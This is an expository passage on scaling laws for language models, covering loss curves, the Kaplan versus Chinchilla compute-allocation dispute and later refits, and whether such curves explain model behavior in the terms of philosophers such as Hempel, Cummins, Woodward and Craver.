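# Scaling laws and benchmark regularities as explanations of model behavior

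## Loss, power laws and benchmark curves

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. Researchers usually fit the formula to a series of small, cheap models and then use it to forecast the performance of a larger, more expensive one. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Their prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as developers scale up training. Researchers have found other regular curves, for instance in test scores and in how predictions improve over the length of a prompt.

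Developers plan training runs around these curves, and some now want to base safety rules on them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that competing companies track their progress by one quantity, the loss, and let it inform shared safety standards. A company could do all of this without knowing what goes on inside its models. Whether the curves explain a model's behavior or only describe it is a separate question.

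### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, four or five characters long on average in English. For a given stretch of text, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a passage to measure how predictable English is. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) that language models are now essentially trained to succeed at Shannon's guessing game.

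The loss is a model's average penalty for its predictions over a large body of text that it did not train on, and lower is better. If the text reads "the cat jumped on the table" and the model gave "table" a probability p after seeing the preceding words, the penalty for that word is −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, 2.30 for one tenth and 4.61 for one hundredth. The penalty uses a logarithm because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add. The penalties for a whole passage therefore sum to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the passage.

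*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that had learned nothing and gave every token equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, the same uncertainty as an even choice among ten tokens. Both numbers depend on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so neither means much by itself, and comparisons make sense only when the text and the splitting method stay fixed.

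A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns a text into probabilities. There may be billions of them, and they start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the actual next token, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the training text. Developers measure the amount of text in training tokens and the amount of computation, called training compute, in total arithmetic operations (FLOP).

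Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per training token. Kaplan and colleagues count about two operations for making a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more for working out how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) built for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The rule is only approximate. For an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while Hoffmann and colleagues report 5.76 × 10²³.

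Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same amount of compute to train, but Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. Performance therefore depends on how developers divide compute between model size and data, and researchers who plot loss against compute normally assume that it was divided well.

All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Commercial models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they practice tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and training reinforces what scores well. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. Two commercial models could therefore have the same pretraining loss and behave quite differently.

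### A power law with a floor

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the area of a square as an example: it is the side length to the power 2. Doubling the side multiplies the area by four, whether the square is a postage stamp or a field. The power, here 2, is the exponent. Loss falls as compute grows, so its exponent carries a minus sign, and the usual formula also has a floor:

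L = E + A / C^a

L is the loss and C is the training compute. Researchers choose the constants E, A and a to fit the measured losses as closely as possible. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. For example, even a very good predictor cannot be sure which name follows "my sister is called" in a stranger's letter. Hoffmann and colleagues describe E as the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text, the information-theoretic measure of its unpredictability. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss, which more training can remove.

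Moving E to the left and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(L − E) = log A − a log C

This is the equation of a straight line, so on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten, the reducible loss falls along a line with slope −a. The formula appeals to forecasters because they can fit a line to the losses of small models and extend it to predict the loss of a larger one.

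The exponent a determines how much more compute a developer needs to reduce the loss by a given amount. Halving the reducible loss requires raising compute from C to C′ such that (C′/C)^a = 2, which means multiplying compute by 2^(1/a). If a is 1/6, that multiple is 2⁶, or 64. If a is 0.05, it is 2²⁰, a little over a million. Doubling the compute removes about 11 percent of the reducible loss in the first case and about 3 percent in the second. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.050, though they used a formula without a floor, so their exponent applies to the whole loss.

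An example with made-up numbers shows the floor's effect. Suppose E is 1.7, a is 1/6, and the starting model has a loss of 2.5.

| Training compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss, L − E | Loss, L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 262,144 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The middle column halves at every step. The right-hand column, the only one anyone can measure directly, falls by 16 percent at the first step and by about 5 percent at the last. A researcher who forgot the floor and drew a straight line through the first two losses would get an exponent of about 0.04 instead of 0.17. The error occurs with real data too. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make estimated exponents less than half their true size.

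Much therefore depends on E, which is estimated in the fit along with the other constants rather than observed. English may not have a single irreducible loss. Scheibner and colleagues measured how well four models predicted text as they were given more of the preceding passage. For ordinary web pages, the average loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters, while for poetry it seemed to level off. It is safest to treat an irreducible loss as specific to a kind of text and a context length. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the exponent can also differ between experimental regimes, and treats the law as a "local empirical model" that holds over a large but finite range.

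### Benchmarks and the other curves

Loss matters to most people outside the field only because a lower loss goes with greater ability. Researchers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right. In 2022, Chinchilla set a record of 67.5 percent on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25 percent.

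Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 10 percent, and its larger successor gives it 30 percent but gives one of the wrong options 40 percent. The loss, which is the negative natural log of the right option's probability, falls from 2.30 to 1.20. If each model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, both get the question wrong, so accuracy does not change.

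*Loss curves* plot loss against compute, parameters or training tokens. They are the most orderly of the regularities, and Kaplan and colleagues followed some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. A plot of loss against calendar date looks similar, but it does not separate the effect of more compute from that of better training methods. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Either more compute or better training methods could produce such a change.

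*Accuracy curves* put a benchmark score on the vertical axis, and researchers disagree about how regular they are. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the observation that accuracy, unlike loss, does not vary predictably with scale. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple power law fits the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores climb steadily with scale on some tasks, level off on others, and get worse on a few.

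In an *emergence plot*, the score stays near chance over a range of model sizes and then rises sharply. Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularized the term in 2022, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this too broad because it would also make every human ability emergent, including talking, which infants cannot do and older children can. They prefer a stricter test, which requires that the rise be sharp and that it be hard to predict where it would occur. Researchers disagree about whether the sharpness comes from the models or from the way they are scored.

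*In-context learning curves* show how well a single model with fixed parameters predicts what follows a prompt as the prompt includes more text or more worked examples. The measurements on web pages and poetry are curves of this kind. Scheibner and colleagues also tracked how such a curve developed while they trained their own model. Predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts kept improving slowly.

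Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so researchers can study trends across many benchmarks together. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the scores as signs of a few underlying capabilities that no test measures directly but statisticians can estimate. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, its Capabilities Index. The top score on that index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. For models without such reasoning, the pace was 6 points a year.

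### Curves and mechanisms

A mechanistic account describes the parts of a thing and how their interaction produces what the thing does. In a toilet tank, incoming water lifts a float, and the float moves an arm that shuts the valve at a certain height. Someone who didn't know this could still time the refills, find that each takes ninety seconds, and predict the next one very well. But if the owner put a brick in the tank to save water, those timings wouldn't show how the refill time would change. Someone who knew about the float could work out that the tank would fill sooner, because the valve would still shut at the same height and the brick would take up some of the room, so the tank would need less water.

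In a language model, the parts are groups of parameters and the numbers that pass between them as the model processes text. A mechanistic account of how a model continues a repeated phrase, for example, would identify the parts that find the earlier occurrence and the parts that copy what came after it. A scaling law does not identify these parts. Its inputs are totals, such as the number of parameters, so it gives the same forecast for any two models with the same totals, even if they learned different mechanisms in training.

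The scaling laws' insensitivity to detail may be a strength. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of their models while holding the number of parameters fixed, and found that shape hardly affected loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to individual molecules. Physicists later used statistical mechanics to derive the gas law from the motion of those molecules, and Kaplan and colleagues hoped to find a similar theory underlying their scaling laws. Without one, they wrote, it was difficult to tell when the laws could be trusted. Theorists have since proposed several derivations, and forecasters have gone on using the curves, often with success. That success leaves open whether researchers know why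 a model will behave as the curves predict.

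## When a law explains and when it only describes

On one influential view, a true scaling law would explain the losses it predicts. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued that scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws together with facts about the circumstances. Philosophers have since found many counterexamples, and few still defend the view. The debate produced most of the distinctions that matter for scaling laws.

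### Deducing an event from a law

One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury briefly drops and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room, so its level falls. Once the heat gets through the glass, the mercury expands too, and it expands more than the glass does. This explanation combines circumstances (a glass tube partly filled with mercury, hot water) with laws (how much each material expands, how poorly glass conducts heat). Together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

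An explanation of this kind has to meet four conditions. It must logically entail the description of the event, require at least one general law for that deduction, be testable by experiment or observation, and contain only true statements. Under the last condition, an explanation that later findings refute was never correct, however strong the evidence for it once seemed. Scientists can explain laws in the same way. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for instance, follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation plus the mass and radius of the earth.

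Explanation and prediction therefore share one logical form and differ only in timing. A physicist's deduction of the mercury's drop is an explanation if made after seeing the drop and a prediction if made beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone could have used it beforehand to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tire blew out" falls short, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

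A scaling law fits this pattern well. Given the formula L = E + A/C^a, its fitted constants, and the compute C that a developer spent, the loss L follows by arithmetic. It is unclear whether the formula is a true general law or a summary of the models that researchers have measured so far.

### Laws that state effects

The philosopher Robert Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that even a true law would not explain anything in this way. He uses Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

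λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

With wavelengths in angstroms (ten-billionths of a meter), n = 3 gives 6,562, a red line in hydrogen's spectrum, and n = 4 gives 4,861, a blue-green one. Johann Balmer found the formula in 1885 by fitting it to measured lines, much as researchers fit a scaling law to measured losses. The formula gives the correct wavelengths, but no one thinks it explains why the lines occur there. Physicists had no good explanation until Niels Bohr's model of the atom, almost thirty years later.

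Defenders of the deductive view concede that Balmer's formula doesn't explain, and they look for a criterion that separates it from laws that do. Cummins suspects they have failed because there is no difference to find. In his view, laws describe what happens and never explain why or how. He recalls Molière's joke about doctors who say opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep.

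Psychologists usually call their laws effects. In the McGurk effect, a person watching a speaker hears a consonant like the one the speaker's mouth appears to make. Someone who is told that they misheard a word because of the McGurk effect learns only that the same thing happens to other people. Cummins expects this in any science that studies a special kind of system, such as minds, livers or engines. The laws of such a science hold because of how the systems are built, so scientists have to explain the laws by describing the parts and their organization. The fundamental laws of motion, by contrast, hold for everything, so they can't be explained by how a particular kind of system is built.

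Scaling laws hold for trained neural networks, so they belong with the laws of particular kinds of systems, such as minds and engines. Some theorists already treat them as something to explain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists discovered as regularities and understood only later. It says that researchers still do not know why loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponent.

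Cummins also denies that explanation and prediction go together. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them by the moon's gravity, and Cummins says this explanation did not improve the predictions at all. In the seventeenth century, anyone could predict that hammering a nail would heat it, but the prevailing theory, which treated heat as a fluid that spreads from hot things to cold ones, could not explain why, because a cold hammer heats the nail as well as a warm one. Conversely, a physicist can explain the swirling path of a falling leaf but cannot predict it. Someone who knows all the rules of a simple computer may also be unable to predict its output without knowing its starting state.

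The tides are a less clean example than Cummins suggests. Since the 1860s, forecasters have built tide tables by adding up waves, taking their frequencies from the motions of the sun and moon and fitting their heights to records from each harbor. The form of the curve therefore came from the explanation, with only the constants fitted to local data. His general point still holds, since the older tables worked without any of this, and a mechanistic account of a language model could likewise be correct and still be of little use for forecasting.

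He does think regularities have an important use, which is to help scientists choose between mechanisms. Suppose two machines multiply numbers and give identical answers. One uses the method that children learn in school, and the other adds a number to itself over and over. The adding machine takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the other machine's time depends roughly on how many digits the multiplier has. The timing curve does not explain how either machine multiplies, but it is good evidence of which method a machine uses. It isn't conclusive, because an engineer could build a third machine that uses the school method and delays its answers to imitate the adding machine. Curves from language models can likewise rule out some mechanisms without showing which of the remaining ones is right.

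### What-if questions

Cummins's argument seems too strong, because it puts Balmer's formula in the same class as the gas law. The gas law gives the result of heating a gas, but nobody can change n in Balmer's formula, because n only numbers the lines. In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation, called interventionism, on this difference. On this theory, a law explains an outcome if it correctly answers what-if questions, such as how the outcome would have differed if someone had deliberately changed one factor and nothing else.

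Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, apply the theory to a balloon that pops because Anna heated it with a hair dryer. The gas law is pV = nRT, where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature above absolute zero. If the pressure stays the same, heating the gas from 20 to 50 degrees Celsius (293 to 323 kelvins) increases its volume by about 10 percent. The law can also be used to calculate how much smaller the balloon would have been if Anna had stopped sooner. Siegel and Craver accept that this explains why the balloon popped.

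Falling barometers reliably predict storms but don't explain them. If someone smashed every barometer, the storms would still come, because both the reading and the storm depend on air pressure. Low tide also predicts high tide without causing it. Interventionism can therefore separate predictive laws that explain from those that only describe, which Cummins thought no one could do.

Craver is a leading mechanist, a philosopher who holds that explaining how a system behaves means describing its mechanism. He and Siegel point out that the gas law and the hair dryer together give a good answer to why Anna's balloon popped, but the law is only a mathematical restatement of the fact that gases expand when heated. To explain the expansion, one would have to say that the molecules of a hotter gas move faster and strike the walls harder.

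The first answer concerns causal history, meaning what led up to an event, and the second concerns constitution, meaning what a thing consists of and how its parts work together. For example, a biologist can explain the kidney's ability to regulate the concentration of the blood by describing how the organ evolved and develops in an embryo, or how its filters and tubes work together now.

The distinction helps separate two easily confused terms, "phenomenological law" and "phenomenal model." Philosophers have used "phenomenological law" for a law about observable things, for a mere correlation, and for a law that follows from something deeper. The gas law is phenomenological in the last sense, and it can still explain events because heating causes expansion. A phenomenal model describes a system's inputs, its outputs and what affects the relation between them, but not how the system's parts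 produce that relation. One equation can be both a phenomenological law and a phenomenal model. Siegel and Craver accept pV = nRT as part of the explanation of the popped balloon but reject it as an explanation of how gases work.

Siegel and Craver wrote in reply to Woodward and Michael Rescorla, who had accused mechanists of dismissing good explanations. Woodward's example was a kind of network model that retrieves a whole memory from a partial cue. He argued that such models explain memory if they capture how things in the brain depend on one another, even though they leave out most of the detail of real neurons. Siegel and Craver answer that a model that gets the organization of the memory system right already describes part of its mechanism, and that a model that matches only the inputs and outputs does not explain how memory works. The two sides disagree less than it first appears, since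 mechanists such as Craver have adopted Woodward's account of causes. They mainly add that his account does little to explain how parts make up a whole.

### What a mechanistic explanation needs

For that second kind of question, the philosophers David Kaplan (not the Jared Kaplan of the scaling laws) and Carl Craver proposed the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). Under this requirement, a model explains how a system works only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those things. A model may meet this minimum requirement while leaving out most of the details, and adding more does not always improve it.

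A scaling law does not explain a model's behavior just because it includes the number of parameters. That number is a fact about the network's parts, but a count of parts gives no information about what any of them does. The amount of gas, n, in the gas law is also in effect a count of molecules, yet Siegel and Craver hold that the law does not explain why gases expand.

Experiments on the parts can mislead too. Suppose a brain region is active whenever people recall something, damage to it destroys their recall, and stimulating it brings memories back. Siegel and Craver note that all of this could be true of a region that plays no role in memory. The activity might be a by-product, the damage might have caused swelling in a neighboring region, and the stimulation might have spread. We could use each finding to answer a what-if question correctly and still not know how memory works.

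Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, can do cleaner experiments because they can read and change any number inside a network exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four requirements for explanations in this field:

- It is *model-level*, which means that it concerns the neural network itself and not the surrounding software that picks tokens or calls other programs.
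- It is *ontic*: it refers to things that are really in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*. It follows the process step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*, so evidence could show that it is wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly contrast the explanations they define with statistical correlations and appeals to general laws, so a scaling law does not qualify. They add that work outside their definition can still be useful. Their third requirement is also stricter than Kaplan and Craver's because it rules out gaps. A sketch that correctly identified two of the ten steps in a computation would satisfy Kaplan and Craver but not Ayonrinde and Jaburi.

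They also require an explanation to do more than match a network's outputs. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside. An explanation that says the machine using the school method multiplies by repeated addition would be behaviorally faithful, since it gives the right product every time, but it would describe the wrong steps.

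Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer a model. They also acknowledge that users deal with whole systems, which may run a model many times or combine several models, so an explanation of one network may account for only part of what such a system does.

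It may therefore be a mistake to ask simply whether something explains. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue that the question in their title is ill-posed when asked of artificial neural networks that predict the activity of neurons in the visual system. They recommend specifying which phenomenon needs explaining, which features of the model are supposed to match the brain, and how much explanatory information the model contains. For example, a network might capture the order of the processing stages without capturing anything that happens at each stage.

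### When details do not matter

Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, thinks that some good explanations do not describe mechanisms. Raindrops differ in size and shape from one shower to the next, but the pattern of spacing and brightness in rainbows stays the same. A physicist could trace the light through every drop in a hundred showers without showing why they all produce the same pattern. To explain that, the physicist would have to show that the differences between the drops do not affect the pattern. Physicists call this kind of sameness universality, and their standard example is that fluids and magnets behave alike near certain phase transitions despite their very different makeup.

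*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) argues that a very simple model can explain the behavior of a whole class of real systems. The explanation comes from showing why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant, not from features the model shares with them. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) uses this idea against Kaplan and Craver, arguing that a mathematical model neuroscientists use in their explanations fits Batterman's description and not theirs.

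Philosophers have also used universality to argue that some explanations in physics cannot be reduced to facts about the parts. Saatsi and Reutlinger reply that this argument fails if explaining means showing how one thing depends on another, a view of explanation close to Woodward's. Even if they are right, it is still worth asking why so many different systems behave alike, and no description of a single system answers that question.

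Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that a network's shape hardly affects its loss. An explanation of Batterman's kind would have to show why this detail does not matter. Simon and colleagues value universal behaviors because they help clarify which phenomena need explaining. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) considers whether the loss exponent stays fixed across models, which would be a larger example of universality. A successful explanation of this kind would show why many networks follow the same curve, but not why one of them gave a particular answer to a particular prompt.

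*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts explanations of language models along four axes: the level of the system described, the method of analysis, the span of time covered and how widely the explanation generalizes. It applies these axes to work on in-context learning and on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to handle new examples long after it has memorized its training examples. Scaling laws and circuit descriptions lie far apart on these axes. A scaling law describes the results of training whole networks, across many models, whereas a circuit description of how one model continues a repeated phrase covers a few of its parts during a fraction of a second of computation, and may apply only to that model.

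### "The loss fell because compute rose tenfold"

Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of the last one, and an engineer says the loss fell because compute rose tenfold. With the made-up numbers used earlier (an irreducible loss of 1.7, an exponent of 1/6 and a starting loss of 2.5), the reducible loss shrinks by a factor of 10^(1/6), or about 1.47, from 0.80 to 0.55, so the total loss falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

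Hempel and Oppenheim could accept this as an explanation if the formula is a true law, but Cummins would object that it only reports another instance of the effect. The interventionist answer seems best here, because the formula also implies that the loss would have stayed at 2.5 if the developer had used the same compute as before. Researchers have tested such claims by deliberately training models with different amounts of compute. A plot of loss against calendar date is more like the barometer, because a developer who waited a year and then trained the same model in the same way would get the same loss.

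The engineer's explanation works best for a controlled series of models that differ only in scale. A developer can raise compute by enlarging the model, training it on more text, or both, and the results differ, as they did for Chinchilla and Gopher. If a company also improves its data and training methods between models, part of the drop has other causes.

The formula does not explain why more compute lowers the loss. An explanation would have to describe what larger networks learn from more text that smaller ones do not, and how their parts use it to make better predictions.

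These distinctions suggest four questions about any regularity in a model's behavior: what researchers predicted in advance, which interventions it covers, what it reveals about the model's parts, and where it stops holding.

Advance predictions matter because a formula with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any set of past results. A correct forecast is not itself an explanation, since tide tables can be accurate without explaining the tides, but a failed forecast counts against the law. The prediction must be definite enough to fail, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that some claims about emergence meet this condition.

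The interventions a regularity covers depend on what the researchers varied. If they trained models of several sizes on the same text, the resulting curve supports claims about changes in size. It may be a poor guide to what happens when a developer changes the text or trains the model further afterward.

Most of the curves provide little or no information about a model's parts, whereas a proposed mechanism should provide a good deal. The test of a mechanism is whether researchers have checked its intermediate steps or only its outputs.

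The limits of a regularity often depend on the mechanism behind it. Woodward suggested to Siegel and Craver that a law about a whole system is true only if certain facts about the system's parts hold. The ideal gas law, for instance, becomes inaccurate when a gas is very cold or highly compressed, because the gas's molecules take up space and attract one another. Knowing this, physicists can estimate where the law will fail before they test it. Forecasters who extrapolate a scaling law have no equally settled theory, so they rely mainly on how far earlier extrapolations held up.

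## Forecasting pretraining loss

Researchers have predicted pretraining loss more successfully than anything else about language models, but they have also made expensive mistakes. For about two years, the best-known scaling law was a poor guide to how large developers should make their models.

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues found power laws for loss in both image and language tasks. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the 2017 work implied that training data should grow faster than model size. Kaplan and colleagues themselves reached the opposite conclusion in 2020. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and fitted three power laws:

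- With ample data, the loss falls as N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters.
- With a large enough model, it falls as D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens.
- With compute C divided well between the two, it falls as C^−0.050.

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6 percent.

### Larger models or more data

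Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with fixed compute can train a larger model only on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, which means the amount of data grew as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as much text.

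Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this advice conflicted with their own laws. If data grows that slowly, the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03 under the data law, but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.050. The two curves cross at roughly 10²⁴ operations and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They concluded that their laws must break down by that point, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there.

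Hoffmann and colleagues came to a different answer in 2022, after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. First, they looked up which run had reached the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small does badly however much it reads, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has read enough, so the loss forms a valley when plotted against size. The bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

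L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

At the best split, moving a little compute between model size and data does not lower the loss. With C = 6ND, this split is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so N should grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both N and D should grow as the square root of compute. All three methods gave results close to this, with exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With ten times the compute, a developer should then train a model about 3 times larger on about 3 times as much text. Equal growth also removes most of the conflict Kaplan and colleagues found, because under their data law the loss could then fall as C^−0.048,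 almost the rate in their compute law.

By then developers had trained several very large models, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion, nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that training a model of Gopher's size optimally would take 17 times Gopher's compute and 5.9 trillion tokens. For Gopher's actual compute budget, they predicted that the best model would have 40 to 70 billion parameters.

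They tested this by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest in their second method. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. It also scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench, another large set of tasks.

The prediction was specific and could have failed, but the test was not perfectly controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training), changed how they split text into tokens, and changed the mix of training data. Some of Chinchilla's advantage may come from these changes. They also had only two large runs to compare and none at intermediate scales.

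### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and that of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. If a schedule is planned for 130 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high after 20 billion, so the loss at that point is worse than in a run planned to end there. This made shorter runs look less effective than they were and distorted the comparison between model size and amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly at larger scales.

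Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their parameter counts because doing so gave cleaner curves. These parameters form a table that holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In 2024 Porian and colleagues, and separately Pearce and Song, traced a major part of the disagreement to this omission. Barkeshli and colleagues note that both groups also found that learning-rate schedules and other factors contributed.

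Leaving out the embedding table matters most in small models. One of the smallest networks that Kaplan and colleagues trained had 2 layers and a width of 128. By their formula, it had about 0.4 million parameters outside the table, while the table itself held 6.4 million. A network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 had 1.47 billion parameters outside the table and only 80 million in it. The second network is 3,750 times larger than the first without the table, but only about 230 times larger with it. Leaving out the table therefore makes model size appear to grow much faster with compute. The table is a small share of the parameters in very large models, so a growth rate fitted to small models without it is a poor guide to how large models grow.

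Barkeshli and colleagues got both results from the same set of two-layer networks. When they counted every parameter, the best model size and the best amount of data grew with compute at nearly the same rate. When they left out the embedding parameters, the exponent for model size was 0.74, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020. They did not need to change the learning-rate schedule for either result, though they suggest that the schedule may matter more in deeper networks.

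Even careful measurements of loss leave the best split of compute between model size and training data uncertain, because loss changes little near the optimum. Kaplan and colleagues observed that models somewhat larger or smaller than the best size need only a little more compute to reach the same loss. A small bias in the measured losses can therefore greatly change the estimated best size.

### Errors in the constants

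The Chinchilla formula also had problems. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. The size exponent barely changed, but the data exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.37 and the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The published data exponent had been rounded from 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. Early stopping also made their confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

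The table applies both fits, with unrounded constants, to Gopher and Chinchilla. Rounding makes some rows appear to be off by 0.01.

| Fit and model | Irreducible loss | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Original fit, Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |
| Refit, Gopher | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Refit, Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

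The two fits predict total losses within 3 percent of each other, and Chinchilla does better in both. They differ much more in how much of the loss they attribute to model size and to data. In the original fit, Chinchilla's data term is much larger than its size term, which implies that Chinchilla should have been even smaller and trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. In the refit, the two terms are nearly equal and the best ratio is about 20, which is what Chinchilla had. The error in the original fit did not invalidate the advice to developers, because the first two methods did not rely on the formula.

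Reading the formula's terms as measurements of separate causes is therefore risky. Barkeshli and colleagues are skeptical of the formula altogether. They trained a small neural network to predict loss from N and D. Its squared error on held-out data was only slightly more than half the formula's, although the network provides no interpretation of how loss depends on N and D.

A more common error is to leave out the irreducible loss, as Kaplan and colleagues did. Suppose the loss really follows L = E + A/C^a. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss is then not −a but

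−a × (L − E)/L

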